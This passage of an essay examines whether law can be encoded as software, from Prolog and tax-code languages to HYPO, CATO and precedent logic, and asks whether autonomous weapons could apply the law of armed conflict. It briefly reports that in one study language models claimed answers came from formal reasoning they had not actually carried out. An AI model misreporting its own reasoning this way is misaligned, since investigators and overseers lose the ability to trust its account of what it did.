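A group at Imperial College London wrote the best-known early example, a program that applied the British Nationality Act 1981. The program, described in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), was written in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of if-then rules. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months, without a lawyer's help. The full translation has about 500 rules, but the group's microcomputer had room for only about 150, which covered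 the ways of acquiring citizenship.

The program works out whether someone was a British citizen on a given date. In a sample session, the user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backwards from that question to the facts it needs and requests them one at a time: when and where Peter was born, who his father is, and what status the father had before the act took effect. It concludes that Peter has been a citizen since his birth in May 1983, because he was born in Britain to a citizen. The user can type "why" to see the purpose of a question, or "how" to see the rules behind an answer.

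An official could check nearly all of these facts on a certificate. But the act also contains vague conditions, such as good character, reasonable excuse and sufficient knowledge of English. The group didn't try to define them. The program assumes that a vague condition holds and includes it in the answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This is useful because the vague terms appear only at the lowest level of the act, and citizenship depends mostly on dates, places and parents. The same method would be of little use for proportionality, because a commander learns nothing from being told that an attack is lawful if the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

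The structure of the act caused more trouble than its vocabulary. Sadri's early rules treated being someone's parent as a permanent fact. A later section of the act allows illegitimate children to become legitimate when their parents marry, so the rules had to specify when someone counted as a parent, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to revising the rules by trial and error.

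Another problem came from a presumption much like the one about civilian status. The act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in Britain was born there to a qualifying parent, unless somebody shows otherwise. A program that makes the closed-world assumption can't prove that an unknown parent qualifies, so it concludes that the parent doesn't and denies citizenship to the babies the presumption protects. The group worked around this by asking the user for the negative facts, and only once both parents were known.

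Sergot and colleagues did not intend the program for official use and tested it on only a limited number of real and invented people. The statute they chose was also convenient because it was fairly self-contained and, in 1983, so new that no court decisions had complicated it.

### Taxes, benefits and traffic

Tax software applies encoded law for millions of people. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code that follows the law clause by clause and lets programmers prove that a calculation is correct. *Catala* (2021) presents another programming language from France, in which programmers write each piece of code next to the article of law it implements. It is intended for law that has well-defined entities and doesn't generally call for human judgement. OpenFisca, an open-source platform that also began in France, calculates taxes and benefits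 and simulates the effects of reforms.

These languages are partly a response to expensive failures. According to *Catala*, contractors tried three times to modernise the software that paid military salaries, but their work had no connection to the underlying statutes, and the system had to be scrapped.

A worse failure was Robodebt, an Australian system that searched for overpaid welfare benefits. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports that legal errors in the system led the government to wrongly claim hundreds of thousands of debts, and that the class action settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion. The program took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, but benefits depended on what they had earned in each fortnight, so even accurate annual figures could be the wrong input for the legal test. For example, a student who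 worked only in the summer appeared to have been earning while on benefits in the winter.

*From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) points out that code is always more specific than the provision it implements, so developers build in their own reading of the law. If tax software uses the wrong rate, however, a taxpayer can appeal to a judge, who will apply the law rather than the code.

Traffic law is a closer parallel to the problem of weapons, because an automated vehicle must apply it while moving. Governatori and other researchers have written Australian traffic rules in defeasible deontic logic so that software can check the manoeuvres of automated vehicles. Speed limits are already numerical, but the rule that a driver may overtake only when it is safe requires somebody to translate "safe" into distances and speeds.

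Programmers can disagree about how to encode even a rule as simple as a speed limit. In an experiment described in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed on an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote software to issue mock speeding tickets. Some programs issued none, and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide for themselves how much tolerance to allow and when one offence ended and the next began.

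### When several people encode the same text

Unlike the programmers in the speeding experiment, the three research assistants tested by Witt and colleagues had legal training and had already worked together on encoding legislation. In late 2020 the assistants translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic. In the first week they separately encoded four exceptions to copyright, including those for research and parody. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on a common list of predicates, and then separately encoded three other sections.

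The researchers compared each pair of coders by counting the predicates and rules they had in common, first in the files as submitted and then after removing differences in tense, capitalization and filler words.

| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates, as submitted | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Predicates, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% |
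| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

The comparison matched the text of the encodings, so these figures exaggerate the legal disagreement. "If A or B, then C" means the same whether a coder writes it as one rule or two. A better test would measure how often the three encodings gave the same answer to the same case. The two weeks also covered different sections, so the meeting may not explain all of the improvement.

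Some differences between the coders did affect the legal meaning, though. One coder treated "research or study" as a single predicate, while another split it into several. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single predicate risked losing a legal distinction. Another provision lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two coders encoded this as an obligation, and the third did not. For vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment", the coders put an asterisk in the predicate's description to show that a person had to decide.

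Witt and colleagues recommend checking each encoding against the statute's context, its purpose and the decided cases. Even a checked encoding is only one interpretation, because only the courts can settle what an Australian statute means, and they don't give advice before a dispute arises. Professional habits also influence the interpretation. Burdon and colleagues (2024) found that computational, legal and regulatory approaches to the same material lead to different choices in the code.

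An obvious remedy is to put a lawyer on the team. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing nine teams of computer scientists with six that paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a tool that advised people whether bankruptcy would cancel their debts. The statute excludes from cancellation debts from fraud, child support and similar family obligations, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

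Only two of the fifteen tools, one from each kind of team, correctly handled the three types of debt, the part of the statute that lawyers consider clear. Each tool only had to assess each debt separately, but many stopped after the first one. Some teams of computer scientists thought that a fraudster could escape repayment by taking out a student loan. The law students mostly understood the statute, but they passed it on in outlines and flowcharts that didn't cover people with several debts. Half of them also took no part in testing.

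The lawyers did change how teams handled "undue hardship". No team without a lawyer recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous, and most of those teams asked users whether it applied to them. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' tests but made them stricter to get boundaries a computer could apply. Several replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people who live above it.

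The participants were students working for an afternoon, so experienced teams with large budgets may do much better. But programmers on a military project could easily repeat the students' preference for a clear boundary over an accurate one. They might replace "taking a direct part in hostilities" with "carrying a weapon", which a camera can detect, and a shepherd with a rifle would then lose his protection from attack.

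Confidence in the tools was also a poor guide to their quality. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students agreed.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now do much of the translation from law to code. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes how GPT-4o turned data breach laws from 13 American states into Python. Nearly all of the code compiled, and the model identified most attributes of the provisions accurately. Both tasks are easier than producing rules that decide cases correctly.

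Code can also run and still be wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews translations by a model from January 2024. When the model invented a function that didn't exist, the program failed and the mistake was obvious. Three other translations ran and looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the errors in them only while preparing the paper. The paper also shows how easily such an error could arise. Wolfram's standard function for geographical distance returns zero metres between a point on the ground and a point 400 kilometres directly above it, so a rule about distance that relied on this function would treat a satellite as if it were on the ground.

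In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could determine if a clause from a real confidentiality agreement implies a given statement, contradicts it or does neither. Five language models translated the clauses and statements into logic, and a separate program called a solver worked out what followed. Translations by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the right answer in 74.5% of cases. The other four models scored between 42.1% and 60.3%, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%.

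For most of the models, the solver's most common mistake was to answer "neither" when the clause implied the statement. The translations tended to omit assumptions that a reader takes for granted but a solver needs. When the models drew the conclusion from the logical version themselves, all five scored higher than with the solver, and Claude reached 83%. However, they sometimes presented an answer as the result of formal reasoning they had not carried out, when the solver had produced a different result. Reasons like these in a weapon's log would mislead investigators.

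The two human annotators also found the task hard. They agreed on 81% of the labels and differed mainly on whether a clause was sufficient without an unstated assumption. For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most lawyers would take this to include spoken information, but under the strict labels this counts as an extra assumption.

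These scores probably understate what current models can do. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests the translation of mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean. An AI judge rejected 25 translations by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5, but a further review attributed only one of the 25 rejections and three of the 29 to translation errors. For six of seven other systems, at least 71% of the judge's rejections were correct. Mathematics is an easier test than law in one respect, because mathematicians can agree on what a statement means before anyone translates it.

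Models already do well on short rules with known answers. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from a single sentence of policy in each of five runs. All five rules passed six hidden test cases, although two first needed a small syntax correction. Models had more trouble finding faults in a large rule set. A set of 64 rules included one that could never apply, and the models noticed it in only two or three of ten attempts, while conventional checking software found every planted structural fault.

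An army could therefore obtain a large and tidy set of rules on attack quite cheaply by having a model draft them, ordinary software check their structure, and lawyers write test cases. The lawyers' part remains difficult because a test case helps only if they already agree on its answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) calls the writing of rules the bottleneck and leaves open whether a language model can reliably capture what legislators intended.

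### Does the law of armed conflict meet the same conditions?

The encodings that work best use numbers and documents as inputs. The law of armed conflict has some inputs of this kind. "Do not attack within 500 metres of a listed hospital" is about as easy to encode as a tax band, if the list is up to date. But no document certifies that a fighter has surrendered or is wounded. Numbers can also mislead, as they did in Robodebt. An army might count the mobile phones in a building and use the total as the number of civilians at risk, but children may not have phones and some phones may belong to fighters.

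Tax law also has courts that can settle what it means, whereas no court has authority over every dispute about an attack. The International Criminal Court can try individuals, but its jurisdiction is limited and its judgments come years after the events. The ICRC publishes influential interpretations, but they don't bind states. A single army can settle on one reading by following its own manual and legal advisers, and a program could represent that reading accurately. But two allies could each encode their own manual correctly and get different answers about the same target.

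People who receive a wrong tax bill usually have time to challenge it, but benefit claimants often find it harder to challenge a wrong decision. Escher and colleagues note that automated systems rarely include a route of appeal, and that people have died while waiting for healthcare that a system had wrongly cut off to be restored. A person about to be hit by a weapon cannot appeal. A lawyer may have days to review the program's reasoning before a planned attack on a bridge, but nobody has that long when the target is a vehicle that will be out of sight in a minute.

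A death caused by a mistaken attack cannot be reversed the way a government can refund a tax payment with interest. A mistaken refusal to attack is easier to correct because a commander can review the case, although soldiers under fire may die in the meantime. Encoded law is therefore safer as a check that can stop an attack than as the only source of permission for one.

### Schieman's objection and the reply to it

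Schieman (2022), of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following the laws of war is much harder than it looks, because people apply rules without noticing how much understanding they rely on. Schieman gives three reasons.

Some rules are as specific as a computer command and others are very general, and they may require, permit or forbid. This variety is the least serious of the three difficulties for a knowledge-based system, because defeasible deontic logic can express all these kinds of rule together.

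Meanings also shift between communities and over time. Article 57(4) of the Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and that rule depends almost entirely on what people consider reasonable. The experiment with "undue hardship" supports Schieman here, since the teams could encode the phrase only by leaving it to someone else or changing its meaning.

Finally, a soldier has to consider many rules at once. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual interprets this as a ban on assassination, which nobody could work out from the article alone. In another of Schieman's examples, the First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement in counter-insurgency wars have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to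 be collecting the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Software can check hundreds of written rules for conflicts, but it can't account for a manual or a battlefield practice that nobody has encoded.

The best reply is that a weapon only needs to behave as the law requires, even if it doesn't follow rules in this sense. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that armies should adopt autonomous weapons if the weapons would obey the law more consistently than soldiers, who sometimes kill out of anger or fear. Whether a learned model had any concept of law would matter little to civilians if it harmed fewer of them than soldiers do.

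Schieman has some sympathy with this reply but doubts that anyone could know what the model had learned. From examples of lawful attacks, it might learn to avoid attacking civilians in most circumstances, whereas the law forbids it in all. The difference might not show until an unusual case arose. Schieman adds that learned models perform poorly in unfamiliar situations. That point is weaker now than when ChatGPT was new, and a language model can also read the treaties and manuals instead of inferring the law from examples.

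Doubts about what a model has learned are harder to resolve because the model has no written rule for a lawyer to inspect. The lawyer has to rely mainly on tests, and would need to think of unusual cases before the weapon encountered them.

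## Reasoning from precedent

When a law uses a vague term such as "undue hardship", lawyers work out what it covers mainly from precedents, meaning earlier decisions. Since the 1980s, researchers have written programs that compare a new case with precedents and argue from the similarities and differences. Such programs could interpret the vague terms in the rules on attack without a programmer having to define them. But they need precedents, and the law of armed conflict has few.

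### HYPO and its dimensions

The computer scientist Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley presented HYPO in 1987. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon calls it the most influential project in the field. HYPO generates arguments about American trade secrets law, under which a company (the plaintiff) can sue a rival (the defendant) that obtained its confidential information by improper means or used it in breach of confidence.

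Cases that lawyers consider alike may have little in common on the surface. In one series, the courts likened a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water to a car because each had a hidden danger. HYPO therefore compares cases on dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case that favour the plaintiff at one end of their range and the defendant at the other. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the trade secret. Another grades the plaintiff's security on an eight-point scale, from minimal measures up to non-disclosure agreements with employees. HYPO has 13 dimensions and 33 cases.

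The program builds an argument in three steps. First, it cites a precedent that a plaintiff won and that is as close as possible to the new case. It then answers for the defendant by pointing out differences and citing precedents that defendants won. Finally, it replies for the plaintiff, for example by showing that a plaintiff with the same weakness has won before. One precedent counts as closer than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more.

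In *USM v. Marson Fastener*, a dispute about the manufacture of rivets, HYPO's best precedent for the plaintiff is *Space Aero v. Darling*. The defendant can reply that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders. The defendant can also cite two cases that the defendant won. One of these shares two dimensions with the rivet dispute and *Space Aero* shares three, but neither of the two precedents counts as closer, because the dimensions they share with the dispute are different.

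The name HYPO comes from Rissland's work on hypothetical cases. If a plaintiff who told five outsiders a trade secret won and one who told 500 lost, lawyers can test their intuitions about a case with 60 by varying the number or adding another fact, such as a bribe. Bench-Capon thinks the finished program could have made more use of hypotheticals.

### CATO and its factors

Ashley later moved to Pittsburgh, where he and Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaces dimensions with factors, fact patterns that each favour one side and are either present or absent. It has 26 factors, 13 for each side, and 148 cases. The plaintiff's case is stronger, for example, if the defendant signed a non-disclosure agreement, and weaker if anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

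Comparing two cases then means comparing two sets of factors. Suppose a plaintiff cites a case that an earlier plaintiff won. The defendant can distinguish it by pointing to a factor that helped the earlier plaintiff and is missing now, or to a factor that helps the defendant now and was missing then. Any other difference strengthens the new plaintiff's position.

CATO also helps students judge how much a distinction matters. It arranges the factors in a hierarchy, where they support or undermine broader findings that bear on five legal issues. Suppose the earlier defendant got the secret by deception and the new one got it by tapping a telephone. The new defendant can point out that this case involved no deception. The plaintiff can downplay this difference, because deception and phone tapping both show that the defendant used questionable means. If nothing in the new case showed questionable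 means, the defendant could emphasise the difference.

Factors are easier to handle than dimensions, but they lose detail. With HYPO, which uses dimensions, lawyers can argue about how many disclosures it takes to harm the plaintiff's case, while in CATO, which uses factors, the analyst who prepares the cases decides this in advance. A targeting program with a factor called "civilians nearby" would treat two civilians the same as two hundred.

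### When a precedent forces an outcome

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides, and later researchers asked which outcomes a set of precedents forces. Prakken and Sartor linked this question to defeasible logic in 1998 by representing each precedent as two competing rules and a priority between them. One rule leads from all the plaintiff's factors together to a decision for the plaintiff, and the other leads from all the defendant's factors together to a decision for the defendant. The outcome of the case shows which rule has priority.

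The American philosopher John Horty developed two models of precedential constraint, the set of outcomes that earlier decisions force in a new case. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty 2025) gives the latest full account, and *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins 2026) restates the definitions.

The result model uses only the facts and the outcome. Let X be the set of factors in a precedent that one side won, and Y the set of factors in a new case. The new case is at least as strong for that side if:

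- Y contains every factor in X that favours that side, and
- X contains every factor in Y that opposes it.

When both conditions hold, the same side must win again, because a side that won with a weaker case must also win with a stronger one. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning.

The reason model also uses the reason the court gave, which consists of some or all of the factors that favoured the winner. The court's decision ranks this reason, and any larger set of factors that includes it, above every combination of the opposing factors in the precedent. A later court may decide either way, as long as its decision does not imply a ranking that contradicts an earlier one. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are better understood as gradually building such a ranking than as creating and modifying rules.

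Mullins gives the example of an airline that refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The passenger sued for discrimination and lost because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. Another passenger then sues over a dog that is also restrained and a risk. The court can't rule for this passenger on the ground that the dog is restrained, because the first decision ranked risk above restraint. But it can rule for the passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, since that factor was absent from the crocodile case.

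### Six factors and one precedent

Suppose an army bombs a building that is a military objective, and a court must decide whether the attack was lawful in other respects. Six factors bear on the decision:

| For lawfulness | Against lawfulness |
|---|---|
| P1: the enemy's regional headquarters is in the building | D1: civilians live next door |
| P2: the attacker gave the neighbours an effective warning | D2: the latest surveillance is six hours old |
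| P3: the attacker used the smallest suitable bomb | D3: a working hospital is within range of the blast |

These factors can occur in 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Suppose the only precedent is a decision that an attack with P1, D1 and D2 was lawful. Under the result model, this precedent settles every case that has P1 and lacks D3. The other four factors can each be present or absent, because P2 and P3 only help the attacker, and the attacker won despite D1 and D2. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, a quarter of the total.

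One of the 16 cases combines factors P1, P2 and D1. The attacker strikes a headquarters with civilians next door, but has warned them and has recent surveillance. The argument for lawfulness is stronger here than in the precedent, so the court must hold the attack lawful.

The precedent leaves the court free to decide either way in a case with P1, P2, P3 and D3. All three factors for lawfulness are present and only one against, but the precedent involved no hospital, so it does not establish whether a hospital outweighs those three.

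Here the reason model gives the same results, because P1 is the only factor that could have been the court's reason. The models differ if the neighbours in the precedent had also been warned, making its factors P1, P2, D1 and D2. The result model then settles only the eight combinations that include both P1 and P2 but not D3. If the court gave only the headquarters as its reason, the reason model still settles 16 combinations, including attacks without a warning.

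Mullins points out that later courts sometimes narrow a precedent by treating as essential a fact that the first court did not rely on. A court could treat the warning this way and so reopen eight of the 16 combinations. If courts are always free to do this, the reason model becomes no different from the result model, and courts' reasons constrain nobody. Mullins therefore treats such narrowing as a limited form of overruling, which needs its own justification. A weapon that relied on the original reason would need an update before its next attack.

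Precedents can also conflict. If another court held an attack with P1, P2 and D1 unlawful, it would contradict the first decision. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) shows that precedent may then require opposite outcomes in a third case, and that the case's factors alone can't determine which is right. National courts can usually follow the higher court or the later decision, but courts in different countries that judge attacks have no such hierarchy between them.

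Larger sets of factors require many more precedents to settle cases. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million combinations. A precedent with two factors on each side settles only one in 8,192 of them, so a lawyer can nearly always find a distinguishing factor. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) proposes applying precedents to one issue at a time. Because each issue involves only a few factors, fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue in the trade secrets hierarchy.

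All of this assumes that an extra factor for one side always strengthens that side. Bench-Capon notes that this may not be true in general. For example, attacking at night spares the staff of a neighbouring office but endangers families in a neighbouring block of flats. "The attack took place at night" therefore can't be a factor, unless the analyst splits it according to who is nearby.

### How well the programs predict decisions

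Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley turned CATO's approach into Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program that predicts case outcomes. In a trade secret case, the plaintiff wins only if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it. The first condition requires that the information was valuable and that the plaintiff tried to keep it secret. The second requires improper means or a breach of confidence. IBP predicts which side wins each issue, using precedents when the factors conflict, and combines the results.

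According to a table in Bench-Capon's article, IBP correctly predicted 170 of 186 cases, or 91.4%, though the text gives 184 cases and 91.8%. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, reached 86.5%. A version of HYPO got 127 cases right and 9 wrong, and gave no answer in the other 50. HYPO's designers had not built it to predict outcomes, and giving no answer may be correct when the precedents do not settle a case.

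At Liverpool, Bench-Capon, Katie Atkinson and others developed ANGELIC, a method for writing out an area of law as a hierarchy of issues and factors. In *ANGELIC II*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) explain that each element has a list of conditions for accepting or rejecting it. The program tries them in order and stops at the first that holds. The last condition is a default, so there is always an answer. On 32 trade secrets cases, a version based on CATO got 25 right, and later versions got 29 and then 31. With so few cases, some of that improvement may come from adjusting the program to fit them.

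Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, applied the method to the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. Their tool matched the court's decisions in 97% of cases on the first pass. They contrast it with JURI Says, a machine-learning model for predicting the same court's decisions, which originally scored between 70% and 85% on past cases but by mid-2022 had been right about only 59.1% of new ones. They see this as a sign that models trained on old cases become less accurate as the law changes.

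The comparison favours the knowledge-based tool, because its users answer questions about the facts of the case, while JURI Says has to work from the text. Both tools also get their facts from judgments, which judges write after deciding, to justify the decision. The description of the facts may therefore hint at the outcome, and a machine choosing a target would have no such description.

### Getting from facts to factors

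The high scores therefore depend on people reading each case and deciding which factors it contains. When Brüninghaus and Ashley had another program, SMILE, extract the factors from case summaries, IBP's accuracy dropped to around 70%.

Identifying a factor often takes legal judgment. One of CATO's factors is that the plaintiff disclosed its secret to outsiders. Telling customers counts as disclosure, but telling subcontractors doesn't, because a business has to do so. In one case, Boeing had given a supplier its designs for aircraft windows, and the supplier kept making the windows after Boeing ended the contract. Atkinson and Bench-Capon imagine a program whose list of options does not include suppliers. They leave the user to decide whether a supplier is more like a subcontractor or a customer, because a program would need too much knowledge to anticipate every such analogy.

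Language models have absorbed much of that knowledge. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, had models write and label nearly 8,000 short passages about invented trade secrets disputes. In a blind human check of 220 passages, the human labels matched the models' on 217. These passages were easier than real cases because each had one main factor, and the researchers discarded any passage in which the models did not confirm it.

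Zhang and Ashley also examined the internal activity of three small language models as they processed the passages. A simple classifier could use this activity to identify, almost without error, which of CATO's 26 factors were present. Such activity might eventually help an auditor check whether a model has recognised a factor for the right reason. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the activity may reflect typical wording rather than the legal concept.

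Models must also reason with the factors they extract. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gave models from mid-2025 the factors of a new case and a precedent, together with a version of CATO's hierarchy. Every model found all the distinctions in all 253 problems. When asked whether a given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, the reasoning models were right in 65% to 92% of problems. When they had to list every distinction that could be emphasised and not downplayed, they succeeded in 11% to 34%. In one failure, a model overlooked a factor that supported the same issue by another route through the hierarchy.

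Newer models probably do better, but a designer doesn't have to rely on them for this step. Zhang and colleagues obtained the correct answers from an ordinary program that applied the definitions. A hybrid system could use a language model to extract the factors and a program like this one to compare the cases.

### What courts have decided about attacks

The most relevant decisions for the law of armed conflict come from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations created in 1993 and closed at the end of 2017.

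In 2003 the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. Most of the incidents were clear-cut, but one involved some weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. In June 1993 two shells hit a football tournament in the suburb of Dobrinja, killing more than ten people. The roughly 200 spectators included many soldiers. A majority of the judges said that even if the attackers had been aiming at the soldiers, attacking such a crowd, which included many children, would clearly have been excessive.

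Under the result model, this ruling makes a later attack unlawful if the crowd is at least as large and also includes many children, and the target is worth no more to the attacker than the soldiers at the match. The ruling doesn't settle whether an attack on a rocket launcher with forty people around it is lawful, because the crowd is smaller and the target more valuable.

The trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina produced a number that a programmer could use more directly. In August 1995 Croatian forces shelled four towns while retaking the Krajina region from Serb forces. According to the appeal judgment in ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, the trial judges in 2011 treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target as deliberately aimed at that target. Opinio Juris' *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report (Updated)* (2012), which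 criticises the trial judgment, reports that just under 5% of the shells fired at Knin landed outside that radius. The judges inferred from these shells an intent to attack civilians, although they had found all the planned targets lawful.

The 200-metre standard lasted 19 months, until the ICTY's appeal judges acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant, Mladen Markač, by three votes to two in November 2012. The judges explained in court that the finding of unlawful attacks had depended heavily on the standard. According to *The ICTY Appeals Judgement in Prosecutor v Gotovina and Markač*, published by the Cambridge International Law Journal, the majority rejected the standard because the trial judges had given no reasons for it, and then found that the remaining evidence did not show the attacks to be unlawful. The majority set no other distance, so anyone who had encoded the 200-metre rule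 in a program would have had to delete it without a replacement. IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, reported that one of the dissenters, Judge Fausto Pocar, complained that the majority's thin legal analysis opened more questions than it answered.

The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), by the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, is not a judgment. The committee examined five incidents and recommended no criminal investigation. Amnesty International noted that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted this advice. One incident was the bombing of Serbian state television's studio in Belgrade, which the report estimates killed 10 to 17 people. The committee thought the deaths were not clearly disproportionate if the studio was a legitimate target.

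The committee considered whether credible information tended to show crimes that the tribunal could try. CBS News reported that it did not interview the people who had directed or carried out the bombing. The committee advised against an investigation because, in every case, either the law was "not sufficiently clear" or investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence against the people responsible (quoted in WSWS, 2000). An analyst therefore can't record a decision that the attack was lawful for any of the five incidents.

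### Why these decisions constrain so little

Courts rarely rule on attacks made during heavy fighting, which is why Ariav, a lawyer at Israel's justice ministry, describes the Gotovina case as an unusual opportunity. Even there, the prosecutor had not formally charged Gotovina with unlawful attacks on civilians. The attacks became central because the trial judges relied on them as evidence of a joint plan to drive Serbs out of the region.

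International courts are also not formally bound by each other's decisions, but a court can follow precedent without being bound by it. The European Court of Human Rights is not formally bound by its own past judgments, yet Collenette and colleagues note that it very rarely departs from them. That court can build a consistent body of decisions because it decides many similar cases, whereas the Yugoslavia tribunal heard few cases about the conduct of attacks and no longer exists.

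An attacker must decide whether an attack is lawful, but a criminal court decides whether the prosecution has proved a particular person's guilt, including their state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt. The statute of the International Criminal Court also requires the expected harm to be "clearly" excessive, a word that the Protocol's proportionality rule does not contain. An attack can therefore be unlawful without anyone being guilty of a crime. If a programmer used criminal convictions to define which attacks are unlawful, the program would permit some unlawful attacks.

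For the same reason, an acquittal does not show that an attack was lawful. When a plaintiff loses a trade secrets case, CATO can use the decision as a precedent for later defendants. But Gotovina's acquittal established only that the evidence did not prove the case against him. If an analyst records it as "shells beyond 200 metres, lawful", the result model will classify every case that is stronger for the defence as lawful too, even though no court made that ruling.

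If the analyst leaves acquittals out, nearly all the remaining precedents are findings that an attack was unlawful. Under either of Horty's models, such precedents can force only the conclusion that a new attack is unlawful. They can stop a weapon from firing, but they can't provide permission for a weapon that needs it before it fires. Occasionally, a precedent other than an acquittal does find an attack lawful. In 2010 German federal prosecutors closed their investigation of an air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, having concluded that the officer who ordered it had acted lawfully. Their conclusion depended heavily on the officer's belief that no civilians were present.

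Armed forces have made many decisions that attacks are lawful, but few such decisions exist elsewhere. Military lawyers advise on planned strikes, and their advice usually stays secret because publishing it would reveal sources, methods and plans. An army could build a private case base from this material, but outsiders could not check it, and it would contain mostly strikes that the army itself had approved. The lawyers would seldom have learned afterwards whether the facts they were given were true.

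### Inventing the missing precedents

Another proposal is to write hypothetical attacks and have a panel of military lawyers, commanders and academics judge them. This solves several problems with real cases. The panel can find attacks lawful as well as unlawful, apply the rules on attack instead of the criminal standard, and work from what the attacker knew at the time. The organisers can also vary one factor at a time, as Rissland intended with HYPO.

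The organisers can also choose the cases that settle the most others. In the example with six factors, each ruling also decides either all the stronger cases or all the weaker ones, so a consistent panel would never have to judge more than 35 of the 64 combinations. With 26 factors, the maximum is about 20 million. But if the organisers divided 30 factors among five issues, with six factors each, 175 rulings would be enough. The precautions in Article 57 suggest some natural issues, such as verification, warning and the choice of weapon. The division works only if the issues are separate, but they can overlap, since poor verification also makes an estimate of civilian harm less reliable.

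A program could check each ruling as it came in. If the panel held the attack with P1, D1 and D2 lawful and later held the one with P1, P2 and D1 unlawful, the program would flag the contradiction. The panel might then correct a mistake or discover that a factor is missing from the list. Experts may also disagree about the same case, and a majority vote would hide this unless the organisers recorded the split.

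A consistent set of rulings may still be wrong. Bench-Capon mentions a neural network that reached more than 98% accuracy on 1,500 artificially generated cases. Such a score measures how well a program has learned the pattern in the data, whether or not the pattern is good law. The panel's rulings also bind nobody unless a state adopts them as orders to its forces.

The rulings would be most useful as limits on when a weapon may act. A commander could allow it to attack only in situations that the panel had held lawful, or where the case for attacking is at least as strong, and require it to refer every other situation to a person. With the single precedent in the example, the weapon would refer 48 of the 64 combinations. Even in the other 16, it would first have to establish the factors that the hypothetical described to the panel, such as the absence of a hospital within blast range.

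## Distinction: from sensor data to legal category

Rules and precedents apply to statements about a case, such as "is a military objective" or "is taking a direct part in hostilities". When a machine chooses targets, something has to produce these statements from camera images, radar returns and phone records. This step takes most of the work in applying the principle of distinction, because little legal reasoning remains once a program has correctly classified someone as a fighter who is neither surrendering nor incapacitated.

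### From a signal to a predicate

Suppose a drone films a vehicle on a road. A detector marks part of the image as an object, and a classifier gives it a score of 0.97 for "truck". A more specialised classifier recognises launch tubes and identifies a type of rocket launcher. Markings, position and radio traffic then suggest which army owns it. Someone could check each of these answers by inspecting the vehicle, but inspection alone could not confirm that it is a military objective, because that also depends on what the treaty means and on what is happening in the war.

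With existing autonomous weapons, people still mostly make the legal classification. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) explain in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that these weapons use target profiles, which people program in advance from technical indicators that a sensor can recognise. The profile for an anti-radar missile might be a band of frequencies. The missile detects a signal in that band, and the people who wrote the profile have already decided that whatever transmits there is a military objective.

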